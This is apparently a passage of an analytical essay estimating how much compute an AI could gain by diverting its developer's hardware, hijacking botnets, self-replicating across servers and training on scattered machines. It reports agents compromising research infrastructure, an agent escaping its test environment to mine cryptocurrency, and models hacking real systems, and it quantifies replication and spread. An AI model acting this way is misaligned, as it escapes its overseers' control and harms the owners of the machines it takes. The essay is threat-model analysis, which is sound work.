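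Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is weak evidence of what share of Anthropic's chips Claude directs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers also report how they allocate compute, which would be more direct evidence.

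At OpenAI, at least, agents had a growing amount of hardware to work with but little control over how much they got. People still set priorities, allocated compute and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' work by type, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it.

### When nobody approved the use

An AI might also take computing power from its own developer. An agent that can already launch jobs on a research cluster would not need to break into anything to run jobs that nobody requested. As agents get broader instructions, it becomes harder to say exactly what a person has approved. Someone who tells an agent to improve a training method may not have expected it to run a thousand experiments.

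In a serious related incident in 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that runs software environments for training. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the agents gained any computing power. The incident shows that agents can get past the limits a leading developer has set on its own machines. It also shows that the owner can respond quickly, since OpenAI could switch off the service that the agents' training depended on.

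A single agent would gain a lot by diverting even a small share of its developer's computers. One per cent of a fleet of 7 million H100-equivalents is 70,000, about 2,000 times the hardware behind a typical researcher's agents. An AI that already had the whole fleet could increase its computing power only by a small multiple, but that limit doesn't apply to an AI running on a small part of it. If a single agent wanted to pursue its own research, its developer's machines might be the largest and most suitable supply it could reach.

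But those machines are rarely idle. Teams at Anthropic make a case for the compute they get, and a team that suddenly had less would have reason to ask why. An agent could change what its approved experiments do without taking chips from anyone, but then it would have no more hardware than before.

### What competes with the AI for hardware

Customers have the strongest competing claim to the computers because they pay for them. Rao said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute its own employees use to run its models. The company forgoes that revenue because it expects faster development to be worth more in the long run. The same reasoning could justify serving fewer customers to free up compute for an AI that was better at research.

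Anthropic could afford to divert computing power from its customers for a while. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and at that rate the money would last a little over three years with no revenue, ignoring other costs. But its commitments for future compute are about six times its cash, so it needs growing revenue or new investors to meet them. A developer in this position could deprive its customers of compute for a few months to speed up its research. If it did so for much longer, it would risk losing customers to rivals and being unable to pay for the new hardware.

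The AI would have to be very good at using extra machines to justify the cost. An agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks needs people to check its work, and a company cannot get more people by reassigning computers. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Until agents can do those tasks too, much of the extra compute would sit idle while people made decisions. Once they can, compute may become the main bottleneck, and a developer would then have the most reason to give the AI more of it.

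### Deliberate restraint

A developer may also decide that faster self-improvement is too dangerous. Jeremy Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic went further in November. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

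Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

OpenAI's experience in August makes the two views easier to reconcile. Delaying one training run leaves the computers running, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Researchers with spare machines tend to find other uses for them, some of which also make AI more capable. OpenAI drew this lesson from its own restrictions and suggested that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute freed by restrictions.

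The 14-day wait is more directly relevant to giving an AI its developer's hardware. It applies just after a model is trained, when the machines that trained it may be free and could be reassigned most quickly. Two weeks per model would make little difference in a takeoff lasting years, but in one lasting days it would give people time to examine the model before it began work on its successor. The wait is voluntary, though, and Anthropic's competitors have no obligation to copy it.

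Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. They doubt that one country could slow down for long enough, because they think making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

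One of their proposals would regulate the division of compute itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, with a minimum amount for outside users. A weaker version could reserve a share s of each fleet for customers. A developer that used a share f₁ for AI-run research could then increase it by at most

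k = (1 − s) / f₁

If f₁ is 10 per cent, reserving 70 per cent for customers would limit k to 3, and the developer could reach 3 only by stopping all its human-led research. Inspectors would also have to distinguish customers' work from the developer's own, because a research agent and a paying customer can use the same model on the same chips.

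## How much could an AI take by breaking into other people's machines?

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI gets extra hardware by taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet. Hacking doesn't require revenue, a seller or a developer willing to reassign machines, and criminals have done it on a large scale for decades. Their botnets give a fair idea of how many machines one operator can take over and how quickly, but they are a poorer guide to how much computing power an AI would gain, because most criminal uses of botnets need very little of it.

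### Botnets and worms

The largest recent botnets hold millions of devices. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* counted 1.8 million in Kimwolf, a botnet that runs mostly on cheap Android TV boxes and routers. By 20 January 2026 it had spread to more than 2 million, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The Internet company Cloudflare put another botnet, Aisuru, at one to four million, as TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* reports. The same hackers ran both botnets, partly on the same devices, so adding the two figures would count some devices twice. Either botnet is several times as large as the biggest one Sotala cited in 2010.

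CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf was only forming in September 2025. If it began that month with a single device and grew steadily, it must have doubled about every 6.7 days to pass 2 million devices by 20 January. It probably started with devices from Aisuru, so its real doubling time may have been longer.

Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help, can spread much faster. The standard example is Slammer, which appeared in January 2003. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected most of the roughly 75,000 machines that were vulnerable to it.

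Slammer was also tiny, at around 400 bytes, and did nothing except spread. An AI that uses the machines it takes for thinking has to put a model on them. Even a small model takes up several gigabytes after heavy compression, about ten million times the size of Slammer.

Kimwolf's operators use their devices to flood websites with traffic and to relay other people's traffic, neither of which needs a fast processor. Illicit cryptocurrency mining does need one, because it turns computing directly into money. The machine's owner pays for the electricity. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by Chinese scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental AI agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

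An attacker can also steal access to a cloud account and leave its owner to pay for the accelerators. Running 100 H100s on a stolen account would add about $7,000 a day to the owner's bill at the late-November price. That is a small theft by the AI industry's standards, but it would yield more useful computing than all of Kimwolf.

### What two million TV boxes are worth

The best measurement of what a botnet like Kimwolf could do for an AI comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), by Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at $55 each, connected them on one local network and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study.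 At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes.

Kimwolf's 2 million devices would make about 133,000 such groups of 15. 华尔街见闻 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, which equals 40 H100s at 2,000 tokens a second each. But 133,000 groups at 0.39 tokens a second produce only about 52,000, or 26 H100s. The 80,000 figure may depend on another assumption about speed, so 26 to 40 H100s is a reasonable range.

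Both figures assume that every box is on all day. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so the number of boxes equivalent to one H100 depends heavily on whether one compares memory or something else.

| What the 2 million boxes have | Total | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 million gigabytes | 100,000 |
| Text output, as 华尔街见闻 gives it | 80,000 tokens a second | 40 |
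| Text output at the measured speed | 52,000 tokens a second | 26 |
| The same, with boxes on for eight hours a day | 17,000 tokens a second on average | 9 |

The botnet has enough memory to hold a great many copies of the model, but the boxes have slow processors and lose more time passing work to one another. Even the lower output figures are too high, because a group can work only while all 15 of its boxes are on, and boxes in different homes would have much slower connections than those in the experiment.

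At late-November prices, renting 40 H100s costs about $86,000 a month, or a little over four cents per box. A botnet owner who earned more than that from each box would get more computing by renting accelerators with the money than by running an AI on the boxes. At ten cents a month per box, the botnet would pay for 93 H100s. So a botnet of weak devices may be more useful to an AI as a source of income than as hardware, though the AI would then have to deal with sellers and shortages like any other buyer.

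A botnet's value to an AI depends far more on its few fast machines than on its total number of devices. If one device in a hundred were a gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's speed, those 20,000 computers, running all day, would match the computing power of 2,000 H100s. That is at least 50 times as much as the same botnet would provide if it were made entirely of TV boxes.

### Models that break in and install a model

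Until recently, experiments on AI self-replication gave the AI access to the target machine in advance. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported on more than a thousand runs without that help (Air, Volkov et al., *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The agent had to break into a server by itself, put a working model there and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

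The researchers made the targets easy to break into. Each was a web application on a closed network, with one planted low-difficulty weakness and no other defences. They didn't tell the agent what the weakness was, but they did instruct it to break in and make a copy. The experiment therefore measured whether models could replicate this way, not whether they would try to without being instructed.

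| Model | Model it installed | Successes / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
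| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Most press coverage focused on the rise from 6 to 81 per cent between two Claude releases nine months apart. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted by Live Science, thought this rise was the really new finding. The samples are small, but the rise is much too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 18 per cent for the earlier model and 65 to 90 per cent for the later one.

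The 81 per cent is for Claude installing a different model, not copying itself. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to install. To copy itself, Claude would also have to steal its own weights from Anthropic and find machines big enough to run them. An AI might still gain helpers by installing a different model, but they would be only as capable as that model.

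The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smallest did best. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre accelerator, matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33 per cent. The larger Qwen models had more trouble copying themselves than breaking in. In the runs that it did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target 64 per cent of the time, but the second agent it launched to do the copying found the model's files in only 26 per cent, and 19 per cent ended with a working copy. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81 per cent of its runs and produced a working copy in 13 per cent. Failures such as not finding the files seem likely to become rarer as models improve.

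Other researchers have had similar results with a different design. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes an agent that found weaknesses in its surroundings about 80 per cent of the time but succeeded at the next step only about 53 per cent of the time. The agent's developers withheld part of its design from publication.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines with data-centre accelerators, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single instruction. It broke into the American machine, installed itself and passed on the instruction, and the copies did the same in Finland and then India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, an average of about 54 minutes each, with no human help.

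If every copy made another every 54 minutes, the number of copies would grow 5,000-fold in 11 hours. That would be close to Yudkowsky's scenario, but the experiment offers little support for it. The researchers set up each machine to lead to the next target, so the agents did not have to search the Internet for one. Every target also had an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. A spreading AI would have to find thousands of badly defended machines that were just as well equipped.

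The chain also shows one success. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, where the researchers tried each step many times, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, each of which used a different weakness. Whether copies multiply depends on

R = n · p

where n is the number of targets each copy attempts before it stops working and p is its chance of success at each. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. At 6 per cent, each copy needs at least 17 attempts, while at 81 per cent two are enough. Better models therefore make spreading possible where targets are scarce or copies do not last long.

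### Replication on household devices

Zhou and Freeman studied whether an AI could spread without data-centre hardware. In October 2026, they reported that small models might be months away from replicating on consumer devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row.

A larger open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, managed the whole sequence in a simplified test. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put the AI worm on one of them. It took over all eight in four of five trials and reached seven in the fifth. But the researchers had left a way into each machine open. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, likewise notes that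 they removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 also installed Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rather than itself. The test therefore measures how well a capable model can organise the spread of a weak one through undefended devices.

Zhou and Freeman were more interested in installing a model on a device than in breaking into it, because household devices differ so much. An ordinary worm fails on a device that its author did not plan for. When they gave Qwen3.5-9B nine kinds of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a small hobbyist board, it got Llama running on eight. Its success rate on unfamiliar devices was 45 per cent at first. When each failed agent left notes for the next, later generations succeeded between 61 and 84 per cent of the time, with no change to the model's weights. Letting Qwen consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because Qwen could not come up with useful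 questions.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a replicator would double in days, and the speed of the TV boxes suggests why. A group of 15 boxes produces 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, so a new copy that required 100,000 tokens would take about three days to make. Starting from one group, the AI would then need 17 doublings, or about 51 days, to fill 2 million boxes. Kimwolf's human operators took under five months to reach that number.

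At the end of those 51 days, the AI would have the equivalent of 26 to 40 H100s. That would roughly double the hardware of the small group with four servers but make no noticeable difference to a leading developer. Zhou and Freeman worry about such a replicator because it has no central point where anybody could shut it off. An AI could do harm with very little computing power if nobody could take it away, but that amount would not speed up its self-improvement much.

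### Would a superhuman AI be everywhere at once?

Long before these experiments, people argued online about whether a superhuman AI would spread throughout the Internet within moments of connecting. One side thought this followed almost automatically, because the AI could do all the necessary thinking in advance and only bandwidth would limit it. They argued that taking over a machine with a known weakness takes milliseconds, that each new machine can attack others, and that lone criminals with ordinary intelligence had already built large botnets.

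The main sceptic compared the AI to the US National Security Agency, which has thousands of staff and years of collected data. The sceptic argued that even if the president ordered the agency to take over the Internet, it could not do so in moments, though it might in days. Nor would thinking faster supply the data, since even someone with a billion years to think on an alien computer would know nothing about the weaknesses of alien software they had never seen. The reply was that an AI would not be in that position, because the software on its own machine overlaps heavily with the software on other machines.

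Others pointed out that machines vary, so a flaw in one company's operating system does not open another company's router, and that easily hijacked computers are often in botnets already. One participant also doubted that an AI could search whole operating systems for flaws without an impractical amount of computing. Opponents answered that an attacker needs only some of the flaws, and that people already found them routinely.

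People who expect an AI to acquire computing power quickly this way are right about much of it. Air and colleagues' agents found weaknesses without being told about them, and Qwen3.5-9B handled most of the hardware it encountered. The notes that agents left for their successors show that some of the work of installing a model on one device can be reused on the next. An AI could presumably do more of that work before it connected.

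But taking control of a machine is different from being able to think on it. Slammer needed minutes to reach its 75,000 machines and left no intelligence on any of them. If an AI passes its files from machine to machine, even instant break-ins would leave it with a minimum time of

T = log₂(N) · F / u

where N is the number of machines, F the size of the files and u the upload speed. A compressed model of 4 gigabytes takes about 27 minutes to send from a home connection at 20 megabits a second. Reaching 2 million machines takes 21 doublings, so the whole spread would last more than nine hours. On connections 50 times as fast, it would take 11 minutes. The machines could also all download a published model at once, as some of Palisade's agents chose to do without any prompting. That would remove the wait for doublings, but only for a model that was already public and a site that could serve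 millions of downloads.

So a superhuman AI might control a large number of machines within minutes and run a small model on many of them within hours. The sceptic's guess of days is closest to what Zhou and Freeman expect for small models on slow devices. Neither estimate implies that the full-sized AI would be running everywhere, since most machines on the Internet could not run it.

### The machines worth taking

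Accelerators in data centres would be far more useful to an AI, and Zhou and Freeman call them a clear, high-value target. They are also usually the hardest to take, because their owners have expensive equipment and paying customers to protect and can afford security staff. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the environments in tests like Palisade's to "soft jelly". He expected much less frightening results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

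Real companies are not always so well defended. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the Internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems, according to Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left its environment connected, and that Anthropic's instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no Internet access. The models had not broken out of the test, but they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

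The three incidents show that the models could get into some real organisations that had not prepared for a test. Three in 141,006 should not be read as a success rate, because most of those runs gave a model no reason to attack anybody. According to Anthropic's account, none of the incidents involved a model keeping control of a company's accelerators and running its own work on them, so they do not show that a model could do this.

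Even a small share of the world's accelerators would provide more computing power than any botnet of household devices. About 36 million of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents are probably outside the sixty or so largest sites. The table compares the botnets above with what an AI would gain by taking one in a thousand of those 36 million, a fraction chosen only for illustration.

| What the AI takes | H100-equivalents | k for the group with 32 H100s | k for a developer with 7 million |
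|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million TV boxes | 26–40 | 1.8–2.3 | about 1 |
| 2 million devices, 1 in 100 of them a gaming computer | 2,000 | 64 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 accelerators outside the largest sites | 36,000 | 1,100 | 1.005 |

With 1,100 times the hardware, an AI would finish Yudkowsky's fifty years of work in about 17 days if its speed rose in proportion to compute. If speed rose as compute to the power of 0.45, the work would take a little over two years, and with his lower exponent of 0.25 it would take almost nine. The AI would also have to keep control of the machines for that long.

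## Could scattered machines do the work of a data centre?

The 36,000 H100-equivalents in the last example would be spread over many buildings. The hardware multiple k adds up the speeds of separate machines as if distance made no difference. That is nearly true for some tasks, but for others scattered machines can do only a fraction of the work of a data centre with the same total speed. The loss depends on how much memory each machine has, how quickly data moves between machines and how often machines drop out.

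### Running a model

A machine needs enough memory to hold the model it runs. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, which would require three 80-gigabyte H100s or nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards. A computer with less memory could keep part of the model on disk, but it would run far more slowly because it would have to fetch that part again for every token.

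Memory also limits speed. To produce the next token of a reply, a machine has to read all the weights that the token uses, so one stream of output can run no faster than

tokens per second = memory speed / size of the weights read

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes. A good gaming card reads about a terabyte a second from its memory and has to read all the weights for each token, so it could generate at most 74 tokens a second in one stream. Several streams can share each read, so the card's total output can be much higher.

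Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project, began training one with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). At 2 bytes per parameter, the machines running it need to read only 46 gigabytes per token, which makes the model faster. They still need more than a terabyte of memory to hold the whole model, so this design doesn't make it any easier to fit on small computers.

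If no single machine is big enough, several can each hold some of the model's layers and pass their results along. Suppose 20 home machines hold 10 gigabytes each of the 200-gigabyte model, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between one machine and the next. Every token has to go through all 20 in order, which adds a full second. Reading the weights takes another 0.2 seconds. A 1,000-token reply then takes 20 minutes, nearly 17 of them spent waiting for the network. (The 15 linked TV boxes were slow even without this delay.)

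The delay comes from distance and the equipment along the way, so more bandwidth would hardly help. A model of this size passes on roughly 20 kilobytes per token, which takes under 2 milliseconds at 100 megabits a second.

The machines are idle for most of that time, though, and can work on other streams. Each needs only 10 milliseconds for its part of a token, so with 120 streams in progress the group would produce about 100 tokens a second in total, though each stream would still get less than one token a second. An AI could use such a group to answer many separate questions, but a single chain of reasoning a million tokens long would take two weeks.

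One way round the delay is to produce more than one token per trip. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a design that produces a whole sequence each time. On three GPU machines connected over the public Internet, at sizes of up to 75.8 billion parameters, it was faster than an ordinary model split the same way. But developers have to train a model for this method from the start, so it would not speed up an existing ordinary model.

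Machines that are close together are simpler to use. NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models across eight of its small DGX Spark computers. For an AI too big for one machine, eight linked computers in one office would be far more useful than eight in different cities.

### Why training is harder

In the usual training method, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every batch, the groups average the changes they have calculated for the weights, and all start the next batch from the same updated model. Inside a data centre, the chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

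For a 100-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, sending it one way takes

1.6 × 10^12 bits / 10^8 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours, and a full training run can need hundreds of thousands of updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. On typical home connections, which upload at about 60 megabits a second, the plain method would take 5,000 years.

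Internet connections carry data 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than the links inside a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that develops training over the Internet. Delays differ even more, with tens or hundreds of milliseconds over the Internet compared with a few thousandths of a millisecond inside a data centre. Even data centres have trouble moving data fast enough for very large training runs, and in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expects this to limit runs above about 2 × 10^28 operations.

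Training also takes more memory than running a model. The most common method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps a record of recent changes alongside the weights. A 24-gigabyte gaming card can therefore train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters by itself, and a server with eight H100s can train one of about 40 billion.

### Exchanging less

Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the traffic. The first is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each group of machines trains by itself for many steps before the groups average their results. According to Epoch AI, its developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The second is to compress each update by sending only the largest changes, in rounded form, and saving the rest for a later one.

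*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. Each group took 30 steps between exchanges, then sent one in 64 of its changes, using 14 bits for each (2 for the value and 12 for its position). For the 100-billion-parameter model, this would shrink an update from 200 gigabytes to 2.7. Sending it would take under four minutes instead of 4.4 hours, and would happen only once every 30 steps.

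Training in separate groups is less efficient than training together, however fast the connections are. Each group changes the model differently, so some of their work is lost when the changes are averaged. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one group to eight loses as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, N groups would do the work of about N^0.8 groups training together, and 10,000 would do the work of fewer than 1,700. Nobody has tested this with anywhere near 10,000 groups.

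A different approach splits the model by layers during training, so that no machine holds all of it. The machines send each other intermediate results as well as updates. In a recent run by Pluralis, each boundary between machines would have carried 671 megabits for every piece of text, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second, but the company designed the model to need only a hundredth of that. Large models suit this approach better than small ones, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time sending data.

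### The largest runs over the Internet

The table compares three training runs over the Internet with Marin's, which uses ordinary data-centre hardware. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes Marin's hardware. The total for Covenant-72B assumes six operations per parameter per token, the standard approximation.

| Run | Parameters | Machines at one time | Total operations | Reported efficiency |
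|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 peers with at least 8 B200s each | 5 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the company's | 3 × 10^22 | 63% of the output of H100s in one cluster |
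| Marin 535B (data centre) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 792 GPUs in 11 linked systems | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) | – |

The percentages measure different things. The first two include only the time lost to communication, not any learning lost by exchanging updates less often.

Covenant-72B learned well, scoring 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023 on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. But Covenant-72B's "peers" each had eight B200s rather than the hardware of a home computer, and eight B200s rent for about $76 an hour at the late-November price.

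The reported communication time also looks short. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. By the compression figures above, each peer had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of 20 peers, which should take more than ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would be about right if the limit applied separately to each of a peer's eight accelerators, but the peer would then need a much faster connection than most homes have.

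Pluralis-8B is a better test of ordinary machines. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, mostly with gaming or workstation cards (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). But each needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection with no more than 80 milliseconds of delay. Almost none of Kimwolf's TV boxes and routers would have qualified.

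The machines in this run had a combined theoretical speed of about 40 H100s, but at 63 per cent efficiency they did the work of about 26. Renting 26 H100s for those 40 days would have cost about $74,000 at the late-November price. The company also could not speed up the run simply by adding machines. The last group of layers held up the rest, but Avraham and colleagues decided against putting more machines on it because the extra copies might have drifted apart and slowed the learning.

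At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the Internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap is smaller for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which the company says took fewer than 10^26 operations. Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of that number. The compute used in Internet runs has also grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that Internet runs will catch up this decade, and it expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough machines, not the connections between them.

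AI companies are also spreading out their own training. Clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres because of power and cooling limits, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from community training over the Internet. A company links a few large sites that it controls and can lay its own fibre between them. An AI with stolen or rented servers would have to use whatever connections they came with.

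### When machines disappear

Machines fail in data centres as well. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Under the plain method, one failed chip stops all the others until engineers or software restart the run, so the method would be useless on machines whose owners switch them off at night.

Newer methods cope much better with chip failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided Google's chips into eight groups that train independently, while a central program averages whatever results are ready. They simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. The chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that can shrink to exclude failed chips. The two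 methods produced 5-billion-parameter models of about equal quality.

The same researchers tested what happens when spare machines come and go. They began with four groups and at times raised the number to 16. Training took 62 per cent as long as it did with four groups throughout, and the model was no worse. An AI that kept acquiring servers could use this method to add them to a training run in progress, although the largest model in these experiments had only 9 billion parameters.

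During the Pluralis-8B training run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and at one point many left together. Training got visibly worse, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Losing machines would therefore slow a scattered training run but not necessarily end it.

### What volunteers' computers do well

Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak in 2020. That was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, and about 2,400 times the speed that Sotala cited for it in 2010. It could use so many volunteers' computers because they hardly had to communicate. Each one downloaded a piece of the simulation, worked on it alone and sent back the result. If a computer went offline, the project could give its piece to another.

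Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to GPT-4's, in 100 days. That calculation counts only the arithmetic, and many of the volunteers' computers would have had too little memory or too slow a connection to take part. By Epoch AI's 8-bit rating, the whole network equalled only about 1,200 H100s, though that comparison again overstates the H100's relative performance.

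### Which of an AI's tasks would suit scattered machines?

Scattered machines are best suited to running separate copies of the AI, provided that each copy fits on one machine or in one building. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, similarly advises its users that running a trained model is one of the jobs they can break into many independent pieces.

Small experiments are nearly as suitable. An AI can send a machine some data and settings, leave it to train a small model and collect the result. Salesforce AI Research's *AutoInfra* already works similarly inside a company: one program chooses the experiments, and another runs them in parallel on separate GPU machines. Marin also prepared for its main run with small experiments, training four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters with about 1 per cent of the main run's compute. These revealed a sign of instability,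 which Marin fixed. Such experiments would still miss methods that work only at large scale.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. Most of its computing goes into having copies of a model attempt tasks, which scattered machines can do, but the copies need new weights as the model learns. They can use weights that are a few steps old, which gives new ones time to arrive. In INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and the machines attempting tasks used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, each new version of that model is 64 gigabytes, which takes 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

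Suppose the 36,000 H100s from the start of this section are split across 4,500 separate servers, with eight in each. The table shows estimates of how many H100s in a single data centre would do the same work.

| Task | What the servers exchange | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of a 100-billion-parameter model | Questions and answers | Nearly 36,000 |
| Experiments on models of up to 40 billion parameters | Settings, data and results | Nearly 36,000 |
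| Attempts for reinforcement learning | New weights every few steps | Most of them, with fast connections |
| One large training run | Compressed updates | About 7,000 |

The last row extends Epoch AI's estimate for eight groups to 4,500 groups, so it is only a rough guide. It is also generous, since a model with more than about 40 billion parameters would not fit on one of these servers during training. If the H100s run at 30 per cent of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take the scattered servers about nine months. The same 36,000 H100s in one data centre would take less than two months.

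### Would coordination cancel the gain?

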